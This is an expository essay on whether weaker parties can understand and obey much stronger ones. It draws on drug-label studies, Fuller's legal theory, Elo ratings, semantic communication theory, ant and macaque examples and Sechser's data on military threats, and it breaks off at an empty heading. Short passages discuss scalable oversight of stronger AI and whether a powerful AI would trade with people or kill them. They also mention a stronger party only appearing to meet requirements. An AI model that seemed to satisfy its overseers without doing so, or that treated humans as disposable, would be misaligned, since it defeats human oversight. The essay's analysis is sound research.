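# Can Weaker Parties Understand and Comply with the Demands of Much Stronger Agents?

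## What a weaker party needs in order to understand and obey

A demand is any request, order, rule or condition that one party wants another to meet, whether or not a threat backs it. The parties may be people, organisations or machines, and the capability gap is the difference in their ability at the task at hand. Such gaps arise in international politics when a great power threatens a small state, in law when a bank's software turns down a loan and the applicant asks why, and in AI research when people have to supervise models that outperform them. In each setting, the weaker party may fail to obey because it misreads the demand, lacks the means to meet it, or sees no point in meeting it.

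### Five conditions

A medical prescription is a convenient example, because the gap in knowledge is wide and nobody is threatening anybody. A doctor prescribes two tablets twice daily to a patient who knows no pharmacology. The instruction succeeds if five things hold:

1. The patient can tell which action the label calls for: four tablets a day, in two doses.
2. She is able to do it. She can pay for the tablets, open the bottle and swallow them.
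3. She can recognise that she has done it, and can show this to the doctor.
4. She can check the claims behind the instruction where that matters, above all the claim that this drug suits her illness.
5. She expects to be better off taking the tablets than leaving them in the cupboard.

Comprehending a demand means knowing what it requires, but not necessarily the reasons for it. A patient can take every tablet on time without knowing why the doctor prescribed them. Complying means doing what the demand requires because someone made it. A patient who is injected with the drug while unconscious has received it without complying.

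People misunderstand even simple instructions more often than one might guess. In a 2006 study, Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues showed 395 clinic patients five labelled bottles and asked how they would take each medicine. Patients understood the labels between 67.1% and 91.1% of the time, according to Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*. Among those who read at or below a sixth-grade level, 70.7% could correctly state the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only 34.7% could count out the day's pills. The most common mistake was to take two a day. Wolf blamed the wording rather than the patients' arithmetic, and said in an account by Northwestern University (2006) that people who can read a label may still be unable to interpret it.

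Plainer wording helps only some patients. The systematic review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes a pilot trial with 76 hospital patients that compared standard labels with labels worded like "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". The new labels helped patients who said they found instructions hard to understand, but had no additional benefit for those with limited health literacy.

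A weaker party can also recognise that it has complied without being able to show this to the stronger party. A patient who finds her pill organiser empty on Sunday night has good evidence that she kept to the schedule. Her doctor never sees the organiser, and would need refill records or a blood test to check.

Most patients cannot judge the claims behind a doctor's instruction. *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions among patients with chronic diseases receiving polypharmacy* reports a survey of 400 people taking several medicines for chronic diseases at a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia. It found that 96.3% correctly understood how long to take their medicines and 79% how much to take, but only 6.5% understood how their drugs interact with one another. About half misunderstood at least one dosing instruction, while nearly all lacked the knowledge that would let them notice a dangerous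 combination. Such patients rely on the doctor's training and on the pharmacist. That is often good enough, so a weaker party needs to be able to check a stronger party's claims only where checking matters.

The patient may understand the label fully and still not expect to benefit from the medicine, for instance because she fears the side effects more than the disease. When a threat backs a demand, the weaker party must likewise expect to benefit from complying, which requires assurance, a credible promise that compliance will avert the threatened harm.

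### Fuller's requirements for rules

The best-known argument that demands must meet conditions of this kind comes from legal philosophy. Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, first published in 1964, tells of an inept king called Rex who sets out to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. As *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarises them, a ruler can fail to:

- make any rules at all, and decide each case ad hoc;
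- publicise the rules;
- avoid the abuse of retroactive rules;
- make the rules understandable;
- keep them free of contradictions;
- keep them within the subjects' powers;
- hold them steady long enough for anyone to act on them;
- administer them as announced.

Fuller held that a system that fails totally on any one of these counts is not properly called a legal system. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), he sees no rational ground for a moral duty to obey a rule that is secret or unintelligible, or that commands the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives a more basic and practical reason, which is that laws are supposed to guide conduct, and secret or retroactive laws cannot do that.

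Most of Fuller's requirements protect comprehension, since a subject cannot work out what the ruler wants from rules that are secret, unclear, contradictory or constantly changing. His ban on rules that demand more than subjects can do is the ability condition applied to law. The requirement that officials apply the rules as announced affects whether subjects benefit from obeying. A driver who is fined despite keeping to the posted speed limit has little reason to keep to it tomorrow. But this requirement does not ensure that obedience benefits the subject, because a faithfully applied rule can still be bad for those who follow it.

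The eight do not require that subjects be able to check the claims on which a rule rests or prove that they kept it, which are two of the prescription's conditions. Legal systems handle proof through procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the right to a hearing and to confront witnesses as a separate family of rule-of-law principles. It also notes that much modern law is so technical that lay people need professional advice to know what it requires of them. People can therefore understand a rule with an intermediary's help, as a patient can ask a pharmacist what the label means.

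Fuller's critics mostly dispute the moral conclusion. Legal positivists, who separate the question of what the law is from whether it is just, point out that rulers can draft and administer hideous laws impeccably. The Pomona College notes add that a boss directing evil henchmen would need to follow the same lessons when giving orders. That seems right, and it makes Fuller's list more useful for comparing unequal parties of all kinds, because it suggests that his requirements apply to communicating any instruction, good or bad. *Declaring Law* (2025) partly supports this reading by matching Fuller's principles to the maxims of ordinary conversation. It places clarity, consistency and constancy under the maxim of manner, roughly the rule that speakers should express themselves clearly.

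### Two directions

In both the prescription example and Rex's kingdom, the stronger party gives the instruction. When the weaker party gives it, the same gap causes a different problem. Suppose the patient asks the doctor for something that will stop the pain, leave her alert at work and not clash with her other tablets. The doctor can understand this and probably do it. The difficulty is now the patient's, because she must state everything that matters to her in advance and then judge whether the doctor delivered it. She also has to hope that the doctor wants to meet her requirements rather than just appear to meet them.

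AI researchers study this second arrangement as scalable oversight, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The weaker supervisors can also be people.

A party can recognise a good answer and still struggle to state everything a good answer requires. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a rule such as "contains a double letter" and a list of 15 words. The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out the full set that satisfied the rule. From the smallest model to the largest, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with every wrong inclusion and every omission, rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for writing out the set. On programming tasks, models wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, because the suites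 imposed requirements that were not in the specification.

Omissions were especially hard to catch. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items. A missing item leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to question. A doctor has the same problem when a patient forgets to mention an allergy. However, the models answered without reasoning first, and when they could restate a rule as a short program, they did so almost perfectly. Reasoning closed the gap on the word lists for one newer model, but results for test suites were mixed. The hard case is a requirement that nobody can reduce to a compact rule, and many of the things people want from doctors are like that.

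### Measuring a capability gap

Phrases such as "much stronger" need a scale. For games the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised and which FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will fare against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score, E, is the average result per game that the ratings predict. For a player rated D points below the opponent, it is

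E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When two players have equal ratings, D is 0, the power of ten equals 1, and each player's expected score is one half. For a player rated 400 points lower than the opponent, the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/(1+10), or about 9%. That score could come from nine wins in a hundred games, or from eighteen draws and no wins. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a gap of 800 gives an expected score of 1/101, or about 1%.

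FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables FIDE uses. The table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.08 for a gap of 392 to 411 points. After each game, FIDE subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a factor, and adds the result to the player's rating. The factor is 20 for most established adult players rated below 2400. Such a player who beats someone rated 400 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.08), or about 18 points.

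Elo ratings compare players only within the pool whose games produced them. A player can also be strong at one game and very weak at another, so *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives AI models a separate rating for each oversight game. Each rating rises with general ability between two plateaus, a lower one where the player is too weak for the task and an upper one where extra ability no longer helps.

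Doctors and patients do not play matches, so their relative strength has to be measured another way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which studies a judge who hears two advisers, uses baseline accuracy, which is how often each party gets the right answer before hearing from the others. The judge must be less accurate than the better adviser and, under a stricter assumption, less accurate than both. Similarly, one could give the doctor and the patient the same pharmacology exam.

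Neither number measures comprehension directly. A player who would score 9% against her coach may have no difficulty following the coach's advice to castle early.

### Checking and producing

The weaker party has a chance in either direction because checking an answer can take much less ability than producing it. In a sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A patient child can check a filled-in grid by reading through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and making sure that the original clues are still in place. Solving the puzzle is harder, because 50 blank cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, about 5 × 10^47, and the solver has to work through the logic that quickly eliminates nearly all of them.

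*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference between checking answers and producing them to search. Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference is the time the search takes. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, asks whether some method can always avoid that long search, so that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computer scientists call the party that offers an answer with an argument the prover, and the party that decides whether to accept it the verifier. In interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check more by questioning the prover.

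Language models also show evidence of the asymmetry. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so the higher checking scores mean that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

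Checking an answer can be easier than producing one and still be unreliable. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After being retrained on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A verifier with this flaw would approve an outdated prescription as well as the current one.

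In some tasks the advantage disappears or reverses. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Checking whether a drug is right for an illness is much more like testing the diet than checking the sudoku. The patient can count her tablets in a few seconds, but she cannot run a clinical trial to test the drug. Work that someone else did beforehand can help her. Wei suggests the same remedy, noting that an answer key makes even a hard competition problem trivial to check. A printed list of dangerous drug combinations similarly helps with part of the patient's problem, because she can look up her other tablets without knowing why the combinations are dangerous.

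## Ants, aliens and messages without a shared language

A doctor and a patient usually speak the same language, but parties that differ much more in ability may not share one. The weaker party can then fail at the first condition, working out what the stronger one wants. Ants are a familiar example. When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people rather than kill them, a common retort is that people do not trade with ants.

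### Why nobody hires ants

Katja Grace (2023), in an essay about the retort, thinks it is broadly wrong in implying that ants have nothing worth buying and that people could simply take it if they did. Ants could clean crevices, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. They could chase other insects off crops, carry glue into a crack, or leave a house so that nobody has to poison them. People can get almost none of this by force, because overpowering a colony yields only some dirt and a tiny amount of food.

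The wages would be low. Grace assumes that each ant needs 2 mg of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kg, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so Grace raises the offer to $5 a day to beat what they could gather on their own. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States. To estimate how much a colony can carry, consider meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony spends three weeks on a 1.5 kg bandicoot, it moves about 70 g a day, which is more than the 50 g or so of crumbs that Grace guesses will fall on the floor of a small cafeteria.

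These figures are not quite consistent. A million ants eating 2 kg a day would finish the bandicoot on the first day, so a colony that takes three weeks must be much smaller or live mostly on other food. If it is smaller, correcting the error helps the argument, because 70 g a day feeds only 35,000 ants, and their sugar would cost about ten cents.

Grace concludes that people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot communicate with them. People cannot tell ants which job they want done or get them to recognise that payment would follow. An AI model can talk to people, so this reason would not apply to it.

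### What a simple demand requires

Grace argues that trade needs very few of the cleverer party's concepts, so people might still be able to trade with a vastly superior AI that thinks in concepts they cannot form. With ants, the message "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot.

The first half of that sentence is a request to move somewhere, which ants do all the time. The second half is harder because, to act on it, the ants would have to understand that what someone else does later depends on what they do now. A householder can drive ants out with a repellent or lure them away with sugar, but then they are responding to a smell, not complying with a request. The offer also goes to a colony, and no ant can accept it for the others.

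So the demand requires few concepts, but ants seem to lack them. People have these concepts, and two humans with no common language can convey "leave or I will hurt you" by pointing and raising a stick. This supports Grace's claim for people, provided that the stronger party wants something it can describe in terms of places, actions and consequences. "Clean this pipe without loosening the seals" is harder to convey, since the ants would have to know what a seal is or follow instructions for every step.

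Some readers think the main obstacle to employing ants is their limited minds rather than the lack of a shared language. Ants are physically able to do the jobs on Grace's list, but a colony that received a clear order to inspect a pipe for leaks might still be unable to organise the work. Grace partly allows for this by mentioning that ants may suffer from "conceptual poverty" as well as a language barrier. If so, a translator would not be enough to make them employable, because they would fail the ability condition as well as the comprehension condition.

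### Dogs, monkeys and parties with nothing to sell

People can communicate with some animals, but mostly own them rather than trade with them. A sheepdog learns commands, works for food and affection, and has no say in the terms. If a breed does the work badly, breeders produce one that does it better. This is a good objection to the idea that communication leads to bargaining, because a sufficiently strong party can own or redesign the weaker one instead. But it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a much stronger party can communicate simple demands to a weaker one, since a dog understands "sit" and sits because its owner asked.

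Monkeys in Bali go further and set their own terms. Around the Uluwatu Temple, long-tailed macaques steal glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors and return them in exchange for food, usually from temple staff. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed these exchanges on 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. Earlier work on the same population had counted 3.3 barters an hour and found that 35.6% of the identified monkeys both robbed and bartered. Staff tried to barter for 98.7% of stolen electronic devices and wallets, but only 8.4% of empty containers such as phone cases and bottles. Among the older monkeys, the value of the stolen object to people was associated with the amount or kind of food they refused or accepted before returning it. Glasses made up about half of everything stolen, but only about 11% of the objects within reach in a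 sample of the scenes. That alone doesn't show that the monkeys target valuable objects, since glasses are also easier to snatch than shoes.

The exchange works without the macaques knowing what a phone is for or the staff having a theory of macaque minds, because each side can see whether it has got what it wanted. The monkeys also have leverage, because an owner who tries to grab a phone back may end up with a broken one. Leca and colleagues list keeping the object undamaged among the things a monkey has to learn. The practice has probably lasted for at least 30 years at Uluwatu. Researchers have not observed it in other Balinese populations where it would be possible, which suggests that monkeys and people developed it locally.

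The barter at the temple is also over in a moment. A promise takes longer, and Grace suspects that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. Payment on delivery would avoid this problem for some jobs. For example, a plate of honey could appear in the garden whenever the kitchen was empty of ants. This works less well for threats, because the weaker party is spared only for as long as the stronger one keeps its word, which can't be delivered on the spot.

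The most serious objection is that the stronger party may want nothing the weaker can supply. Grace concedes that AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people do, whereas ants can still do things that people cannot. The economic principle of comparative advantage only partly answers this objection. It implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at every task, because the worse one can specialise in whatever it is least bad at. But the principle compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it does not show that the stronger party gains more from trade than from killing the weaker one and using its land.

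Grace answers that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. This offer is worth only what it saves the other side. If poisoning a nest costs $10 and a plate of honey that gets the ants to leave costs $1, a householder who cares nothing for ants should still prefer the honey. If the price of poison falls to 50 cents, the offer is worthless, however well the ants understand it. So whether a powerful AI would bargain with people depends on its aims and alternatives as well as on language.

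### How a weak party can question a strong one

People have established a little communication with monkeys but none with ants. Computer scientists have studied whether two parties can always build communication from nothing. Their answer relies on interactive proofs, which they developed for a different problem, dealing with a strong party who may be lying. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover partly random questions and accepts the prover's claim only if the answers pass its checks. The verifier follows a fixed procedure, although AI researchers have also trained models to act as verifiers.

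The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the dots. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by handing over the relabelling, which the verifier then checks line by line. Showing that they differ is harder, because it means that every relabelling fails, and a graph with just 20 dots has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, of them. The verifier can nevertheless test the claim that two graphs differ:

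1. She flips a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. She asks which of the two graphs it came from.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, and even the most powerful prover can only guess. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ passes one round with probability ½ and 20 rounds with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the graphs differ without comparing them herself.

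Interactive proofs can settle far more than this. Adi Shamir and others showed that they can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems, given enough time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of at most 50 moves with ten options at each. Such a game can go up to 10^50 ways, but a computer can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it never has to store much more than the current line of play. A weak verifier could not finish this search in a reasonable time, but she can still find out the answer by questioning a strong prover.

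### Alice and Bob

All this assumes that when the prover answers "the first graph", the verifier knows what the words mean. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) drops that assumption. In the paper, Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power, contacts Bob by radio. Bob is an ordinary computer that can make random choices and has only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Neither knows any of the other's language.

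One earlier attempt at talking to aliens was Lincos, a language the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960 to teach mathematics, physics and even simple stories by radio. Juba and Sudan object that it works only for a "humanlike" recipient, a term that hides many assumptions about how the recipient will interpret the message. They also doubt that full agreement on meaning is attainable. If Alice uses "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "counter-clockwise", she and her listener may converse sensibly without ever discovering the difference.

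They therefore specify what Bob wants from the conversation, which is the correct yes-or-no answer to a problem too hard for him to solve alone. Bob is the weaker party and makes the request, whereas in Grace's ant example the request comes from people, the stronger party.

Some Alices are useless, such as one who stays silent or transmits noise. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful for a problem if some efficient partner, not necessarily Bob, can get the right answer from her with probability at least 2/3 on every instance, whatever anyone has said to her before. Because she only has to be able to help *somebody*, she can use any language. The condition about earlier conversation excludes an Alice who flips a secret coin each time to decide whether to reverse her answer, since Bob could not use her replies without knowing the coin flips. The condition also ensures that Bob cannot spoil his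 chances by talking nonsense to her at the start.

Their main theorem is that a single Bob can solve any problem in PSPACE with the help of any Alice who is helpful for the hardest problems in that class. He works as follows:

1. He lists all possible interpreters, which are programs that turn his questions into signals for Alice and her signals into answers.
2. He picks an interpreter, a time limit and a tentative answer, yes or no.
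3. He runs an interactive proof of that answer, with Alice and the interpreter together in the role of the prover.
4. If most of many repetitions succeed, he accepts the answer. Otherwise he moves on to the next combination.

The time limits are there because some interpreters would run forever, and Bob gradually extends them as he goes down the list.

The proof works because a wrong interpreter does no more damage than a dishonest prover. Interactive proofs protect a verifier from false claims whatever the prover does, even if it sends gibberish. Suppose Bob is testing whether two graphs differ, and Alice replies with a high or a low tone. Bob first assumes that a high tone means "the first graph". If it means "the second", all her answers will be wrong, and he tries the opposite reading. If her tones have nothing to do with graphs, she will be right about half the time under either reading,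 and both will fail.

But the more interpretations Bob tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by accident. Suppose the two graphs are the same and Bob tests 2^20 interpretations for 20 rounds each. Each interpretation has a 2^-20 chance of passing by accident, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. With 40 rounds each, it falls to about one in a million. Juba and Sudan's Bob similarly repeats his tests enough times to allow for the number of candidates.

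Without knowing Alice's language, Bob cannot use her help to solve problems outside PSPACE. For any such problem and any strategy of Bob's, Juba and Sudan show that there is an Alice who is helpful to somebody but misleads Bob. They assume that if an Alice is possible, so is the same Alice with her messages translated by any efficient and reversible dictionary. This assumption expresses Bob's ignorance of her language. If he understood and fully trusted an all-powerful Alice, he could get the answer to any problem. If he understands her but does not trust her, older results on interactive proofs show that he can solve the problems in PSPACE. He reaches the same limit if he trusts her but does not understand her, because in both cases he can use only what he can check.

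Alice doesn't have to be all-powerful for the idea to work. Juba and Sudan consider an Alice who solves only some instances of a problem. Bob can check her solutions directly, as a child can check a filled-in sudoku. He looks for a pair of translators, one for his questions and one for her replies, that produces valid solutions reasonably often.

### The price of having no dictionary

Bob's method is very slow. An interpreter that takes k bits to write down is one of 2^k of that length, and Bob may have to try nearly all of them. For 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 candidates, which would take him about 12 days at one second each. For 40 bits, the length of a five-letter word in ordinary computer text, he would need about 35,000 years. He is still efficient in the theorem's sense, because for any given Alice his running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The search for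 her language multiplies that time by a constant, but the constant can be enormous. A third party who knew both languages could spare him the search by giving him the right interpreter.

A cleverer search does not help in general. Imagine a family of Alices, each of whom stays silent unless a message begins with her own k-bit password. Each is helpful, since somebody could know the password. Suppose some Bob always gets the right answer from them in far fewer than 2^k steps. If he talks to an Alice who never replies, he will finish before he has tried every password, so at least one of the password-protected Alices would have treated him in exactly the same way. He has to be right with her, so the answer he reached in silence must also be right, and he never needed help. Computers could then solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time by themselves, given coin flips and a small chance of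 error. The problems that can be solved this way form the class BPP, so the exponential number of steps is unavoidable unless BPP equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists do not believe.

Juba and Sudan's later paper, *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010), points out that this argument depends on Alice using her password to keep strangers out, in which case she intends the search to be long. Other passwords are meant to be easy to guess, such as the standard opening characters that a PostScript printer expects at the top of a file. The paper represents Alice's intentions as a probability distribution over the kinds of user she was designed to serve, and Bob's expectations as another distribution over the same kinds. To measure the overlap, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each kind of user and adds these up. If Bob assigns a probability of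 0.5 each to users of protocols A and B, while Alice was designed for users of A with probability 0.1 and users of C with probability 0.9, the overlap is 0.1.

The time Bob needs then grows polynomially with 1 divided by the overlap, rather than exponentially with the length of the interpreter. If Bob has two rival theories about Alice, he can give half his probability to each and lose only a constant factor. This explains why a laptop can quickly identify the type of device plugged into it. The result is much less encouraging for communicating with aliens, because the method needs some overlap to begin with, and Juba and Sudan see no consensus on what makes a language "natural".

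Users can also fail less often when the task is simple. Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* considers a long series of exchanges in which the user receives a message, sends a reply and learns only whether the reply worked. Finding the right way to reply is the same problem as on-line learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of predictions and finds out after each one whether it was right. A cautious learner that makes at most m mistakes yields a user that fails at most m + 1 times. For some simple rules, such as replying "yes" whenever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, the number of failures is polynomial in the length of the rule. This approach fails for more complicated rules, and Juba and Vempala conclude that users will need richer feedback than success or failure.

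### Sensing

Most communication does not involve hard yes-or-no problems. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the approach to goals of any kind. A user wants something done, a server may be able to help, and an imaginary referee decides whether the goal has been met. The user may not see the referee's verdict, so he needs a way to estimate it, which the paper calls sensing.

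A sensing function gives a yes-or-no signal that the user can compute from what he has observed. It should be safe, meaning that it eventually raises the alarm whenever things are going wrong. It should also be viable, meaning that, with a suitable server, it stops raising the alarm when things are going well. The user needs both properties because either one alone is trivial to satisfy, by always raising the alarm or by never raising it.

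Given such a signal, the user can try different ways of communicating and drop each one as soon as the signal indicates failure. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a computer that does not know which file format a printer expects. It tries every format and checks what comes out. If the printer works for any computer, it will eventually work for this one. They admit that "try and check" is an obvious strategy and do not recommend building machines that go through every possible protocol, but they prove that no strategy can do much better in general. They also show that sensing is both necessary and sufficient for a goal that the user has to achieve in a single bounded attempt. For goals that go on indefinitely, where a finite number of failures does not matter, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary.

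In this version, the server does not have to be more powerful than the user. A printer is much simpler than the computer that sends it files, but it is useful because it can put ink on paper. The macaques are like the printer, since they know nothing about phones but are holding one. What matters in the theory is whether the party that wants something can tell when it has got it, regardless of the size of the capability gap.

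### Goals that the weaker party cannot check

The main limitation is that a user may be unable to sense progress. Goldreich and colleagues give two reasons for this. The user may lack access to the relevant information, or may lack the computing power to interpret it. Both apply to the patient with a prescription. She can tell within an hour whether a tablet has relieved her headache, so she could in principle learn to get painkillers from a pharmacist who doesn't share her language, by pointing at packets and noting which ones help. She cannot learn this way which tablet will lower her risk of a stroke in twenty years. Juba and Sudan suggest that detecting computer viruses and filtering spam may involve problems beyond PSPACE, in which case their method would not work for those tasks either.

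Bob can succeed without understanding Alice. Success means he has found an interpreter that works for his purpose, and Juba and Sudan say explicitly that we should not conclude he has learned her language. The interpreter may still be enough for him to comprehend a demand. But an interpreter that has passed every test on one kind of question may fail on the next kind, and Bob would have to start checking again.

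The theorems also assume that Alice will help anyone who addresses her properly and will want nothing in return. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) argues that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are verifiable and compatible. Goldreich and colleagues include a version in which each party has its own goal, so that a server might want payment, but they deliberately set aside the question of which goals can be achieved together. The objection that people might have nothing an AI wants raises that question.

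We can also reverse the roles in the theory, so that the stronger party makes the demand and the weaker one has to work out what it means. Dog training is a fairly good example. The dog tries various things, and the owner gives it a biscuit when it does the right one. The biscuit serves as the dog's sensing function, which the owner has supplied on purpose. An ultimatum such as "go over there and we won't kill you" gives no such feedback. An ant colony that misinterprets it dies before it can try a second interpretation, while one that happens to obey observes only that nothing bad has happened, as on most other days. A stronger party that wants obedience would do better to start with small, prompt penalties that stop as soon as the ants move in the right direction. Goldreich and colleagues similarly urge engineers to design systems in which users can tell whether they are making progress.

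## Threats by powerful states against weak ones, 1918–2001

Governments can read an ultimatum and ask about anything unclear in it, so threats between states show how often a weaker party complies when it knows what the stronger one wants. Over most of the twentieth century, targets complied fully less than half the time, and less often when the state making the threat had the larger military budget.

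### The 210 threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The economist Thomas Schelling called such threats compellent, to distinguish them from deterrent threats, which are meant to keep the target from changing things. For example, an order to remove missiles from Cuba is compellent, unlike a warning not to invade.

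Sechser includes only demands that a government made explicitly. An unstated demand might fail simply because the target misunderstood it, and such failures wouldn't help explain why states refuse demands they understand. The dataset therefore measures compliance with demands whose meaning was clear to both sides. The messenger could be informal, as in the Cuban missile crisis, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy made the most explicit American threat in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. That threat counts because the Soviets believed Kennedy had the president's approval.

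The dataset also separates compliance from defeat. Iraq rejected an American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition then drove its army out, so Sechser records the threat as a failure and the use of force that followed as a success. Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981 does not count as compliance either, because the American threat to use force had faded by then.

Challengers, as Sechser calls the states that make the threats, obtained full compliance in 87 of the 210 episodes.

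| Challenger | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 210 | 41.4% |
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Partial compliance counts as failure in all these figures. The comparisons also take one factor at a time without controlling for others, and Sechser warns that they are no substitute for a fuller analysis. The nuclear result rests on only six successes, and the challenger plausibly invoked the use of nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956. So the 18.2% is the success rate for threats by nuclear states, most of which were not nuclear threats. Sechser also mentions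 a study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal that found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win crises.

Targets seem to care whether a threat is serious. Challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded four times as often as those that did not. It is therefore odd that the states best able to carry out a threat succeeded less often than the others.

### Stronger states can afford to ask for more

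Part of the answer may be that states choose which threats to make. A weak state may dare to threaten only when it is confident of success or wants very little. A powerful state can risk making threats in hard cases and demanding more. It would then fail more often even if each of its threats were more likely to succeed than a weaker state's would have been in the same dispute.

Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, works this out in a model where choosing a demand is much like choosing an asking price. The challenger doesn't know whether a war would cost the target a little, making it "tough", or a lot, making it "soft". Suppose that a territory is worth 100 and the challenger has an even chance of winning a war for it. The war would cost the challenger 20, a tough target 10 and a soft target 20. A tough target expects to get 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it will give up at most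 60 to avoid a war, and a soft one at most 70. If the challenger thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is tough, it does best to demand 60, which both kinds accept. Demanding 70 would bring it only 58 on average, because a tough target would fight.

Now suppose the challenger is stronger. Its chance of winning is 60%, its cost of war falls to 5, and the targets' costs double to 20 and 40. A tough target will now give up to 80 and a soft one all 100. The challenger could safely demand 80, but demanding 100 brings an average of 86.5, so it demands 100 and is refused 30% of the time.

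In this example, the stronger challenger fails more often but still gains more. A low success rate therefore does not prove that power makes a given demand less effective. Proving that would require comparing equally large demands on similar targets, and the percentages in the dataset do not control for demand size or target.

### A reputation for giving in

The model can also include a later dispute. Suppose the strong challenger has an even chance of raising a second issue, also worth 100. If a soft target yields now, the challenger learns that it is soft and will demand everything next time. If it fights now, the challenger believes it is tough and later demands only 80. Fighting therefore gives the target an even chance of keeping 20 later, which is worth 10 today. The target will refuse any first demand above 90, although it would have given up all 100 if there were no later dispute.

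A challenger that anticipates the damage to a target's reputation can demand 90, or demand 100 and pay 10 in compensation, and soft targets will still comply. This damage therefore explains failed threats only if challengers misjudge it. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong challengers tend to underestimate it, because military strength contributes to information problems, and that they therefore compensate targets too little.

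Sechser's main illustration is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, a new border near Leningrad and several islands in the Gulf of Finland, so that Germany could not attack the city through Finnish territory. At one stage, Soviet negotiators repeatedly pointed to a map and asked whether Finland might give up this or that island. The Finns realised that Moscow was testing how far it could push them, and refused to cooperate.

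The talks failed and the Red Army attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Stalin had believed that the Finns would not dare to refuse his demands. They understood the demands and were able to meet them, but thought it better to refuse.

Finland's refusal is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the Finns feared Stalin would demand more whatever they did. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, prefer this kind of explanation to Sechser's. A target that expects intolerable demands whether or not it gives way may as well keep what it has, even if it doesn't expect its resistance to impress anybody.

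### The promise not to punish

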